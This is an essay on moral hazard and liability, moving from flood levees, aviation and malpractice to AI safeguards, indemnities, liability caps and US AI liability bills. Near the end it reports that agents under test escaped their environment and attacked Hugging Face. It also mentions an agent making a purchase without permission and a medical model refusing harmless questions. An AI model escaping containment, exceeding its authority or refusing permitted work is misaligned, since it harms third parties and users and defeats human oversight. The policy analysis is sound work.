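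Rising flood losses don't prove that the defences backfired, because the country was also getting richer and more populous, and losses might have risen faster without the defences.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, gave the problem a broader name, the safe development paradox. Burby argued that by trying to make hazardous areas safer, the federal government had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic damage. The paradox covers any measure that makes a dangerous place seem fit for development, not only levees.

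### How losses can rise when floods become rarer

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 houses stand on a floodplain. Each year there is a 9% chance of an ordinary flood, which does $40,000 of damage to each house, and a 1% chance of an extreme flood, which does $150,000. A levee would stop the ordinary floods. An extreme flood would flow over it and do $200,000 of damage to each house, because water arrives suddenly when a levee fails.

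| Situation | Yearly chance of a flood | Loss in an extreme flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 houses, no levee | 10% | $15 million | $510,000 |
| 100 houses, levee | 1% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| 400 houses, levee | 1% | $80 million | $800,000 |

If the number of houses stays at 100, the levee cuts the expected loss by about 60%. If the number grows to 400, the expected loss is higher than before the levee, even though floods are ten times rarer. At 255 houses, the expected loss is the same as before the levee.

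However, some of those houses would have been built anyway. If the number of houses grew by 2% a year without the levee and 3% a year with it, after 30 years there would be about 181 houses without the levee and 243 with it. The levee would still reduce the expected loss from about $923,000 a year to $486,000, but it would raise the cost of an extreme flood from about $27 million to $49 million.

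Simulations give some support to the higher damage per house. In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016) modelled floods of several sizes with and without the Sny Island levee system in Illinois and Missouri, and included levee failures. The levees prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. But according to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, they raised the risk of damage for up to a third of the homes behind them and 22% of the commercial buildings.

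The Sny Island levees also moved some of the risk to other people. In the simulated floods, keeping the river off one side of the floodplain raised the water in Hannibal, Missouri, by up to eight feet. An insurance policy may encourage its owner to take more risk, but it doesn't directly increase flooding elsewhere.

### How much building followed

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, estimated that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades but shrank over time. They compared changes in protected and unprotected areas, which is better evidence than counting houses behind levees. The 2% and 3% growth rates in the example above roughly match their estimate, but the damage figures do not come from their work.

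The broadest US study, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023), matched thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of yearly land-use data. It found that after levees went up, urban growth sped up more in the protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties. The pattern was stronger in the central and western United States, but it was far from universal, and urban growth slowed in some counties after levee construction.

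Over the decades the levee effect weakened and then reversed. Ding and colleagues suggest that US laws and regulations were responsible. That fits the evidence that building rules reduced construction on Florida's floodplains. But Larry Buss, an Army Corps official, explains in *Unnatural Disaster* that once a levee meets the NFIP's standards, floodplain management ends behind it. The rules might still have limited development behind the majority of levees, which never qualified. The land behind older levees may also have been filling up, which would slow growth even without regulation.

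People behind levees also buy less flood insurance. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, found that it fell by 20% after levee construction. Part of this drop could be a sensible response to lower risk, but they cite earlier research in which homeowners misunderstood how much risk remained. A household that drops its policy gets no insurance payout if the levee fails.

FEMA can later accredit a levee, which lowers premiums and ends the requirement to buy insurance behind it. In *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, Longenecker (2019) studied eight US cities and found that levees were associated with a greater value of homes at risk. Longenecker also blamed accreditation for leaving residents more vulnerable by ending the insurance requirement. Vinnakota and Ziff collected accreditation dates and found no further fall in insurance when levees were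 accredited. The lower price may have offset the end of the requirement, or many households may have already stopped buying insurance when they saw the levee.

### Whether levees cause growth or follow it

Governments don't place levees at random. Comparing places that have levees with places that don't will exaggerate the levee effect if governments build them where they expect a town to expand, and understate it if they build them to protect poor or declining areas.

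In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) studied the levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936. In 1940, the neighbourhoods that would later get levees had cheaper houses, fewer people and more flood risk than other neighbourhoods. This makes it less likely that levees simply went to places already booming, although officials may still have expected these areas to grow.

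To separate cause from effect, Ouazad and Kahn compared neighbourhoods just inside and just outside the official boundary of the protected area from 1940 to 2010. Flood risk changes gradually across that boundary, but the official label changes abruptly. House prices rose on the protected side, partly because they were catching up from a low level. That suggests buyers respond to the label as well as to the protection itself.

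The results for population are less clear. Most boundary comparisons show protected neighbourhoods becoming denser. A broader comparison within counties shows more people and homes for about four decades after the Act, but fewer by 2000 and 2010. A levee makes land more attractive, but if builders can't add many homes, it may raise prices instead of bringing in more residents. The levee effect on house building therefore seems real, but its size depends on the place and the period.

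Developers can also build before a levee exists because they expect one. White's team saw them build as soon as the government announced a project. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used floodplains to illustrate a similar problem. A government might prefer that nobody build on a floodplain and threaten never to protect anyone who does. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the money. Builders know this, so they ignore the threat, and the government ends up building the levee.

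Ouazad and Kahn simulated this effect. In their model, a government that can stick to a long-term plan builds levees and then lets them gradually decay, because promising to maintain them would draw in more people. A government that can't commit builds a much larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose where to live, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

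### Building just outside the regulated zone

The mapped edge of the 100-year floodplain might have some of the same effect as a levee. Federal flood rules and insurance requirements mostly stop there, so people may treat a house just beyond it as safe. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, tested this idea in 2,330 counties by measuring how much land people had developed at different distances from the edge.

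In 2019, the strip extending 250 metres outside the floodplain contained 24% of all developed land. About 15% of the strip was developed, compared with 6% of the land inside the floodplain and 4% of the land more than two kilometres away. When Hurricane Florence hit Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, an estimated 23% of the flooded buildings were in this strip, although FEMA's maps classed the land there as having minimal risk.

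This is weak evidence that the line itself attracts building. The next strip out was almost as developed, at 14%. If the line attracted building, growth should have been fastest next to it, but from 2001 to 2019 developed land grew by 17% to 20% in every zone outside the floodplain. People also like to live near water, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge, and towns grew up along rivers long before FEMA drew any maps. The line probably keeps some building out of the floodplain, but the study can't show how much of that building moved to land just outside it.

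### Safeguards as levees for AI

An AI safeguard could have a levee effect if it prevented frequent, minor failures and so persuaded companies to use AI where a rare failure would do much more harm. Suppose a business lets an AI agent make 1,000 purchases a month. One in a hundred goes wrong and loses an average of $100, so the expected loss is $1,000 a month. The business then adds a monitoring system that catches nine out of ten errors, which cuts the expected loss to $100 a month.

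Encouraged by this, the business lets the agent make 5,000 purchases and raises its spending limit, so each uncaught error now costs $300. The agent makes five uncaught errors a month instead of ten, so anyone who judged safety by the number of incidents would think the system had become safer, but the expected monthly loss is $1,500.

The expansion might still be worthwhile. If the business pays for the errors itself and knows how well the monitor works, it can weigh the extra $1,400 against the benefit of 4,000 more purchases. The expansion becomes a problem when the business overestimates the monitor or when its customers bear the losses.

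Households behind a levee bought less insurance, and businesses with a good monitor for an AI agent might similarly stop paying people to check the agent's work. A levee also protects many houses, so they all flood together when it breaks. If thousands of deployers rely on the same vendor's monitor, one flaw could expose all of them at the same time.

Emergency preparation is a less exact counterpart to a levee. A plan to shut down a faulty model or restore data from backups limits the damage after something goes wrong, so it is more like raising a house, though it could still encourage wider use of AI. If companies expect the government to build cyber defences around whatever AI systems hospitals and banks come to depend on, they have less reason to wait for those defences before deploying the systems. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people likewise build on a floodplain because they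 expect the government to protect them with levees.

The levee studies are only indirect evidence about AI, because none of them measured how companies respond to safeguards. Researchers could test this directly with similar methods, by comparing businesses that received a new monitor early with similar businesses that received it later. They could record how many tasks each business gave to AI, what permissions it granted and how much human checking it kept. The size of the levee effect is a poor guide to what they would find, because AI use can expand much faster than a town can.

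In an interview with UC Davis, Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny Island study, says levees make sense when they protect people and buildings that are concentrated, valuable and already there. Downtown Sacramento meets that standard, but Natomas, also in the Sacramento area, doesn't, because it was largely undeveloped floodplain until a levee opened it to billions of dollars of construction. Developers and the local tax base gained, while residents and taxpayers bear the remaining risk.

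A similar distinction would help lawmakers and insurers judge AI safeguards. A monitor added to a system that hospitals already use reduces harm as long as their use stays the same. If a developer cites the monitor as the reason to let a model control something new, lawmakers and insurers should compare the new use with the monitor to no new use at all.

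## Promises of compensation to users and customers

A floodplain homeowner chooses where to live, suffers the flood damage and receives the insurance payment. With AI, different people often fill these roles. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer chose to release the model, but the hospital and its patients, who may never have used it, suffer the loss.

Flood insurance is first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. Like liability insurance, it can make a policyholder careless, but a careless homeowner still has to live through the flood and can lose things insurance can't replace, such as family photographs and months of normal life. By contrast, a company fully insured for harm to strangers may lose very little when the harm occurs.

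| Party | Chooses the risk? | Suffers the loss? | Closest flood counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who lets an AI agent shop for them | Largely | Yes | Homeowner on a floodplain |
| Business that uses AI on its own accounts | Yes | Yes | Homeowner on a floodplain |
| Business that uses AI to serve its customers | Yes | Shares it with customers | Landlord on a floodplain |
| Developer | Yes | Mostly no | Builder who sells houses behind a levee |
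| Bystander | No | Yes | Resident of Hannibal, where other people's levees raised the water |

A company can appear in more than one row. A bank is like the homeowner when its lending model loses the bank's money, and like the landlord when the model wrongly turns down applicants.

Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt bystanders. Markets discipline companies better for accidents to customers, who can take their business elsewhere, than for accidents to bystanders.

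### When both sides could prevent the harm

Making injurers pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it. Victims can often take precautions too, but a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to. *Unity in Tort, Contract, and Property* (Cooter 1985) calls this the paradox of compensation. *In Defense of Compensation* (Kaplan 2018) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle will do $10,000 of damage to a neighbour's crops unless the neighbour builds a $1,000 fence. If the rancher must pay for the crops, the neighbour has no reason to build the fence.

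Suppose, with invented figures, that a business lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and the agent has a 10% chance each year of sending $100,000 to a fraudster. The developer could spend $3,000 on fraud detection that cuts this chance by five percentage points. The business could spend $2,500 to have a clerk confirm large payments, which cuts it by four percentage points. Both precautions are worth their cost because they avert expected losses of $5,000 and $4,000, respectively.

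If the developer compensates the business in full, the developer adds the detection and the business skips the clerk. If the developer pays nothing, the business uses the clerk, and the developer adds the detection only if it fears losing customers. Splitting the losses equally is worse than either arrangement because neither side would act. The developer would have to spend $3,000 to save $2,500, and the business would have to spend $2,500 to save $2,000.

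No other split of the loss leads both the developer and the business to take precautions either. The developer adds the detection only if it bears more than 60% of the loss, and the business uses the clerk only if it bears more than 62.5%, but their shares can't total more than 100%.

Courts can avoid this trade-off by refusing compensation to careless victims, a rule called contributory negligence. In the example, the developer would pay only if the business had a clerk confirm large payments. Skipping the clerk would save the business $2,500 but leave it with at least $5,000 of expected loss, so it would use the clerk. The developer would expect to compensate careful customers in full, so it would add the detection as well. Most US states now use a milder version, comparative negligence, which reduces the payment according to the victim's share of the fault.

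These defences do less to limit how much customers use an agent. A business that confirms every large payment could double the number of payments its agent makes, and the developer would pay for any extra fraud. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* finds that strict liability gives injurers the best incentives, but recommends keeping negligence for harm within voluntary transactions, because victims in those transactions also influence the risk.

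Kaplan objects that a victim's precaution may only move the harm. Cattle that meet a fence can wander off and trample another farmer's field. A company that makes itself a harder target for AI-written scam emails may likewise send the criminals to a competitor, in which case compensation that discouraged such defenses would do little damage. The objection is much weaker for backups, which help a company recover without making anyone else worse off.

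The paradox also depends on victims expecting to be paid in full. Kaplan cites an estimate that only 2% of Americans injured in accidents find it worthwhile to sue, and money is a poor substitute for health. So one might expect compensation to have almost no effect on people whose own carelessness could kill them, and pilots of small aircraft are a good test of this.

### Pilots who lost the right to sue

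By the early 1990s, people were suing US manufacturers of small aircraft over ones built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech stopped making small aircraft, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which freed manufacturers from product liability claims over aircraft that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok 2012) uses the Act to study how owners and pilots respond to liability. A change in liability usually affects both the manufacturer's precautions and the customer's, so the two effects are hard to separate. But a manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents among such planes probably reflects what owners and pilots did.

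When manufacturers' liability ended, the people who could no longer sue became about 13.6% less likely to have an accident, according to Tabarrok's own summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

The main estimate in Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper was lower, a drop of about 11%. They used records from 1982 to 2003 to compare older and younger planes before and after the Act, allowing for differences between models and years of manufacture. A separate comparison of only planes that turned 18 after the Act passed found almost the same drop. The drop disappeared when they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. Comparing only planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

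Owners flew less and took more precautions. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low starting point. The working paper's evidence on precautions comes from accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. Careless and careful pilots should be about equally likely to have these accidents, so the planes involved are a rough sample of the whole fleet. After the Act, the crews in this sample were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

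The evidence on major accidents is less clear. The working paper found a decline only in minor accidents, while Tabarrok's summary of the published article reports that major accidents without mechanical failure also declined.

This is strong evidence that compensation can reduce victims' care, even when their lives are at stake, but much weaker evidence that freeing AI developers from liability would make AI safer. Manufacturers had already designed the planes in the study, whereas AI developers keep changing their models after release and would have less reason to make them safer if they were no longer liable. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against generalising, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots can get a lot of safety information. A business that doesn't know how its AI agent tends to fail may not know what precautions to take.

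Liability also seems to have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that manufacturers' rising liability costs cut sales of new planes by 90%. The fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Something similar could happen with AI if liability made new models so expensive that businesses kept using older, less reliable ones.

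### Copyright indemnities for business customers

If a model's output copies a protected text or picture, the copyright owner may sue the business that published the output. Several AI vendors indemnify their business customers against such claims and defend them in court. Like a driver's liability insurance, this covers the business for harm to someone else.

An unconditional indemnity would encourage customers to be careless. Vendors offer filters that block output matching protected material, but these can also block output that a customer wants. A customer with an unconditional indemnity could switch the filters off and leave the vendor to pay for any lawsuits.

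Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, a customer loses the indemnity for output if it disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filters or safety features, or if it knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe someone's rights. For example, a business that asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character and prints it on T-shirts would have trouble arguing that it didn't know.

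Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly exclude customers who know, or reasonably should know, that their use violates other people's rights. The indemnity has no separate condition about filters, but it excludes claims arising from a customer's inputs, changes to the output or breach of the agreement. It covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. This division seems sensible, since customers choose their prompts but not the training data.

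Microsoft asks for more from customers who can adjust the safety systems themselves. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a business that builds a product on the Azure OpenAI Service to instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test whether the product reproduces other people's material, and deal with any significant continuing problem the tests reveal. For most text products, the business must also keep the filter for protected text switched on. It must save the test results and, when it asks Microsoft to take over a claim, prove that it met the conditions.

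Suppose, again with invented figures, that a business faces a 3% yearly chance of a $500,000 copyright claim with the filter off and a 1% chance with it on, and that the filter costs the business $4,000 a year by blocking useful output. The filter prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth using. With an unconditional indemnity, the business would switch it off to save $4,000. With OpenAI's condition, switching it off would leave the business with an expected loss of $15,000 a year, so it would keep the filter on.

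The conditions work less well for precautions the contracts don't list or a vendor can't check afterwards. They also don't limit how much output a customer produces. Vendors often charge by usage, so a customer that produces more usually pays more. But the price per use is generally the same for a low-risk customer summarising its own meetings and a high-risk one publishing illustrations.

If a business customer loses its indemnity, the copyright owner can still sue it, and the customer must pay any damages from its own funds. Conditions on an indemnity can therefore keep customers careful without reducing what victims receive, as long as the customers have enough money to pay. Contributory negligence differs because the careless party is also the one who goes unpaid.

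Customers can recover little under the contracts for most other losses. Anthropic's terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar limit, with exceptions that include gross negligence. Neither limit applies to the indemnity for output. A business that pays $50,000 a year for an AI agent could therefore recover at most $50,000 if an ordinary error by the agent cost it $2 million. It would bear at least 97.5% of the loss, so it would have nearly as much reason to be careful as if it were promised no compensation.

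OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to cover claims against OpenAI that relate to applications they have built. If someone sues OpenAI over a customer's chatbot, the customer may have to pay. For harms other than copyright infringement, these contracts are more likely to weaken the vendor's incentive to take care than the customer's.

### What users can and cannot prevent

OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and monitor their accounts. Anthropic's terms require business customers to decide where a person should review the model's output before they use or share it.

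Users are often in the best position to take these precautions. A business knows which payments would ruin it and which files an agent doesn't need to open. It can set a spending limit, require approval for large transfers and keep backups. If someone promised to repay every loss in full, some businesses would probably stop taking these precautions, just as some pilots apparently flew less carefully when they could sue.

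Users can do much less about flaws in the model itself. They can't retrain it or inspect its training data, and they may not notice a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. Human review is impractical when an agent takes thousands of actions an hour, since checking every one could cost more than the agent saves. The reporter whose agent bought eggs without permission could have withheld the payment details but couldn't have fixed the model's failure to ask first. Refusing to compensate users for faults like these would do little to prevent harm, except by discouraging them from using the model.

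Bystanders usually have the fewest ways to prevent harm. A pedestrian hit on the pavement by an AI-controlled vehicle could hardly have avoided it, so a promise of compensation would barely affect how careful pedestrians are. The hospital in the earlier example could have reduced its losses by keeping backups. A court or compensation fund could award compensation for the harm from the attack, except the part that ordinary backups would have prevented.

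## Liability caps and legal shields for AI developers

Bystanders can do little to prevent AI accidents, so they depend on developers and deployers to do so. Fear of a large court judgment gives those companies one reason to take care, and a liability cap or legal shield weakens that fear. Some caps limit what each victim can recover, as most US limits on medical malpractice damages do. Others limit what an injurer pays for a whole accident, as US nuclear law does.

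### How a cap changes a safety budget

A liability cap preserves a developer's incentive to prevent accidents that cost less than the cap but weakens its incentive to prevent larger ones, which affects which accidents it tries hardest to prevent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that liability is capped at $2 billion and a developer has enough engineers for only one of two safety projects, each costing $15 million a year. The first would halve a 10% yearly chance of a $500 million accident, and the second would halve a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident.

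| Project | Expected harm prevented per year | Firm's yearly saving without a cap | Firm's yearly saving with a $2 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk of the smaller accident | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Halve the risk of the larger accident | $100 million | $100 million | $20 million |

The developer would choose the second project without the cap but the first with it, even though the second prevents four times as much harm. The cap would thus shift the developer's effort toward preventing frequent, small harms and away from preventing rare, large ones. If the developer had enough engineers, it would do both projects even under the cap, because each saves it more than $15 million.

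A cap can also remove a developer's financial reason to limit deployment. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so wider use may make a single accident bigger without making accidents more frequent. Suppose a developer's liability is capped at $2 billion, and a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. If doubling deployment raised that harm to $20 billion without changing its probability, expected harm would rise by $100 million a year, but the developer's expected liability would stay at $20 million a year.

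### How a shield turns safety into a list of duties

A conditional shield protects a developer from damages if it carries out a list of duties. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, and can get the shield by publishing a safety plan and a report at a cost of $5 million. It would comply. But once it had the shield, spending $60 million on a programme that halved the risk would save it nothing in damages.

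If lawmakers made the programme a condition of the shield, the developer would run it, because losing the shield would cost $200 million a year. For the same reason, it would also pay $150 million to meet a condition that prevented no harm. Because a shield gives a developer a strong reason to meet its conditions, its effect on safety depends heavily on whether lawmakers choose conditions that prevent harm.

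Negligence also protects a firm that meets a standard of care, but a court decides what the firm could reasonably have done to prevent the particular accident. A legislature writes the conditions for a legal shield in advance, which tells developers more clearly what they must do but can leave out precautions that nobody had invented yet. This seems like a serious weakness for AI, where a safety test that is state of the art today may be inadequate in two years.

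Lawmakers can reduce this problem by giving developers weaker protection. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give certified companies a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that a court would assume they had met the Act's requirements unless someone proved otherwise (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A certified company would still have a reason to fix a danger that the certifier missed.

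### The case for limiting liability

A legal cap on liability mainly protects the developer's own money above the limit of its insurance policy. Supporters say caps make risks insurable, because an insurer can't easily price a policy if a jury might award any sum. But insurers already protect themselves with policy limits. An insurer that sells a developer $300 million of cover doesn't owe $10 billion, even if a court awards that much against the developer.

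The case for a cap is stronger when lawmakers require insurance. They can set the cap at the most coverage insurers will sell, so that insurance covers everything a developer might owe. If they set it much lower, developers will have less reason to buy coverage. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their risks unless they are also liable for the harm.

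Another argument for caps is that unlimited liability would deter investors. But shareholders can already lose no more than they invested, and bankruptcy effectively caps what the company itself can pay.

The argument for a cap is more persuasive when an AI product has large benefits that its developer can't charge for. Suppose a medical model prevents $500 million of harm a year and causes $50 million, but earns its developer only $40 million after other costs. Full liability would drive it off the market, and patients would lose far more than they gained. A low enough cap would keep it on sale. A public payment for its benefits would also keep it on sale, and the developer, still fully liable, would have a reason to reduce the $50 million of harm.

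*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes easing liability for technologies that have proved safer, such as future self-driving cars, and imposing strict liability for a subset of AI harms. This avoids giving dangerous products the same relief as safe ones, but it requires deciding what counts as proof of safety.

Companies also want predictable law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that conflicting state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on ordinary accident law, because norms for AI are still forming.

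These reasons support clearer or more uniform rules more strongly than they support a cap. Congress could set one national standard without limiting damages. Under a cap alone, a developer still wouldn't know which precautions to take or whether it is responsible for a customer's mistake. A cap also does little for a small developer that can't afford to defend a lawsuit.

Finally, fear of lawsuits can lead people to take precautions whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. For example, an AI developer might make a medical model refuse harmless questions. Economists have studied this problem most closely among doctors, who may order unnecessary tests to protect themselves in court.

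### What happened when states capped malpractice damages

Many US states cap patients' non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. Patients can generally still recover their medical costs and lost earnings in full. States adopted these caps at different times, so researchers can compare how care changed in states with new caps to how it changed elsewhere.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that patient safety gradually fell after states adopted liability caps in the 2000s. They tracked complications that good hospital care can often prevent, such as some infections after surgery. The gradual decline is consistent with hospitals slowly spending less on safety.

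In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) used US birth records and found that caps on non-economic damages led to more caesarean sections and more complications during labour. A cap lowers the damages a doctor or hospital can expect to pay for harming a patient through an unnecessary procedure, but they still get paid for performing it.

The caps made care worse, but the other reform had the opposite effect, even though it also limited what some defendants had to pay. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of the responsible parties, often the one with the most money. When states moved away from this rule, caesareans and complications fell. Doctors probably had more reason to be careful once their hospitals could no longer end up paying for their mistakes.

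*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that caps on damages reduced the quality of treatment, but found signs that quality improved where the law began holding doctors to a higher standard of care. This suggests that the standard of care may matter more than the size of the award, which is somewhat encouraging for legal shields with demanding conditions.

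In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied full immunity from liability. Active-duty members of the US armed forces couldn't sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their families could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When some military hospitals closed, patients moved to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Comparing these groups, they found suggestive evidence that immunity modestly reduced spending on hospital care, without measurable harm to patients.

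The four studies disagree about whether weaker liability harms patients, partly because they measure different things. Preventable complications are a fairly direct measure of carelessness, so Zabinski and Black's findings deserve considerable weight. A study may also find no measurable harm because the harm was too rare to detect. But the military study is hard to reconcile with the claim that doctors become reckless as soon as nobody can sue them.

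Doctors also differ from AI developers in ways that make the reassuring malpractice results less useful here. Insurance usually pays malpractice damages, so a cap affects a doctor's own finances less than it would affect those of a mostly uninsured developer. Doctors also need a licence and see the patients they hurt, which gives them reasons to be careful besides liability. A malpractice cap typically removes part of one patient's award, while a $2 billion cap would remove 80% of a developer's liability for a $10 billion accident.

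### The nuclear industry's shared pool

The Price-Anderson Act is the closest existing model for a cap on catastrophic AI liability. Congress passed it in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could ruin them.

The Act provides two layers of funding to compensate victims. Each site with a large power reactor must first carry the maximum liability insurance that private insurers offer. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all such reactors must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Insurers call this a retrospective pool because the owners pay after the accident. The cap is the sum of the two layers. If the harm exceeded the cap, Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act doesn't guarantee them full compensation.

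The Act limits how much the industry pays. In exchange, after the most serious accidents, operators must give up important legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence to be compensated.

Suppose ten AI developers formed a similar pool, in which each had $300 million of insurance and promised up to $1 billion towards any member's accident. If one developer then caused $10 billion of harm, its insurer would pay $300 million and each of the ten developers would pay $970 million. The victims would receive full compensation, but the developer that caused the accident would pay less than a tenth of it.

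A precaution that lowered that developer's yearly risk by one percentage point would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The developer would save $9.7 million in pool contributions, its insurer would save $3 million, and the other nine developers would save a combined $87.3 million. Most of the savings would therefore go to competitors, who can't take the precaution themselves but might press the developer to do so. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators set up an industry body to inspect one another's plants.

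Critics call the Act a subsidy that leaves the public carrying the risk of the worst accidents, but *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) treats nuclear power as a successful precedent for AI. The paper proposes that frontier developers carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic AI accidents, with mandatory insurance. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if a supplier or deployer contributed to the harm.

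The US nuclear industry's safety record doesn't settle whether liability caps weaken safety efforts. Federal regulators license and inspect every reactor, so plants might have been equally safe, or safer, without the Price-Anderson Act. A nuclear operator also stands to lose its own reactor in a serious accident, a loss the cap doesn't cover, whereas an AI developer would still have its model after criminals used it to shut down a power grid. Nuclear power shows that a cap can coexist with strong safety efforts, but it gives little reason to expect those efforts from an industry with weaker regulation and less of its own property at risk.

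### American proposals to shield developers

The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals make errors using their AI products. According to PYMNTS, a developer would qualify only if it published the model's key design specifications and a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it tends to fail. The bill text on congress.wiki would override state claims against a protected developer but allow claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

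If a doctor relies on a model that recommends the wrong dose, the patient could still sue the doctor but usually not the developer. This gives the doctor a strong reason to check the dose, and the model card might help. Shielding the developer makes less sense when a competent doctor couldn't notice the error, because only the developer could have prevented it. A developer could also keep its immunity by publicly disclosing that its model often gets doses wrong, although doctors might then refuse to buy it.

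The Illinois bill on frontier models, SB 3444, covers much larger harms. Its exception for recklessness would keep a developer liable for ignoring a grave danger it knew about. But a developer that was merely careless would pay nothing, even for a catastrophe, if it had published the required safety documents.

Under the White House's framework for federal AI legislation, as The Fulcrum summarises it, developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't recover damages from the developer, and the criminal would be unlikely to have enough money to pay. The developer would also have less financial reason to make the model refuse such requests.

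By September 2026 the administration was talking about liability very differently. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rules out taking responsibility away from AI companies and says the government will not give them a liability shield. He told Congress the same month that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

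In November, Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability in return for disclosure, which is in tension with that refusal. The two would be compatible if companies received only limited protection for the information they report, but not if they were shielded from paying for the harm.

Congress could also shield developers by overriding state law without giving victims another way to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a bill that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. As of September, the negotiators had not published the bill's text. If victims could sue over a breach of the duty, the bill might strengthen the incentive to prevent harm. If only the government could enforce the duty, the incentive would depend on how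 often the government acted.

### Bills that would make developers pay more

Developers may escape liability even without a legal shield. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that few legal precedents settle who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave no one liable.

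In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible, but that was a political judgment and doesn't establish a legal claim.

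Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

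Under a US senator's bill described in 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its AI agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. The "should have known" standard stops developers from escaping liability by avoiding tests that might reveal a danger, but operators have no such pressure to investigate.

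The developer is held to a form of negligence standard, so a company that took reasonable measures would owe nothing for attacks that still happened. But the criminal penalties add an incentive that insurance can't remove. Insurance can cover damages, but not the prison sentences that Murphy has said executives could face.

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would give developers a reason to limit how widely they deploy a risky agent, which the Hawley-Murphy bill would not.

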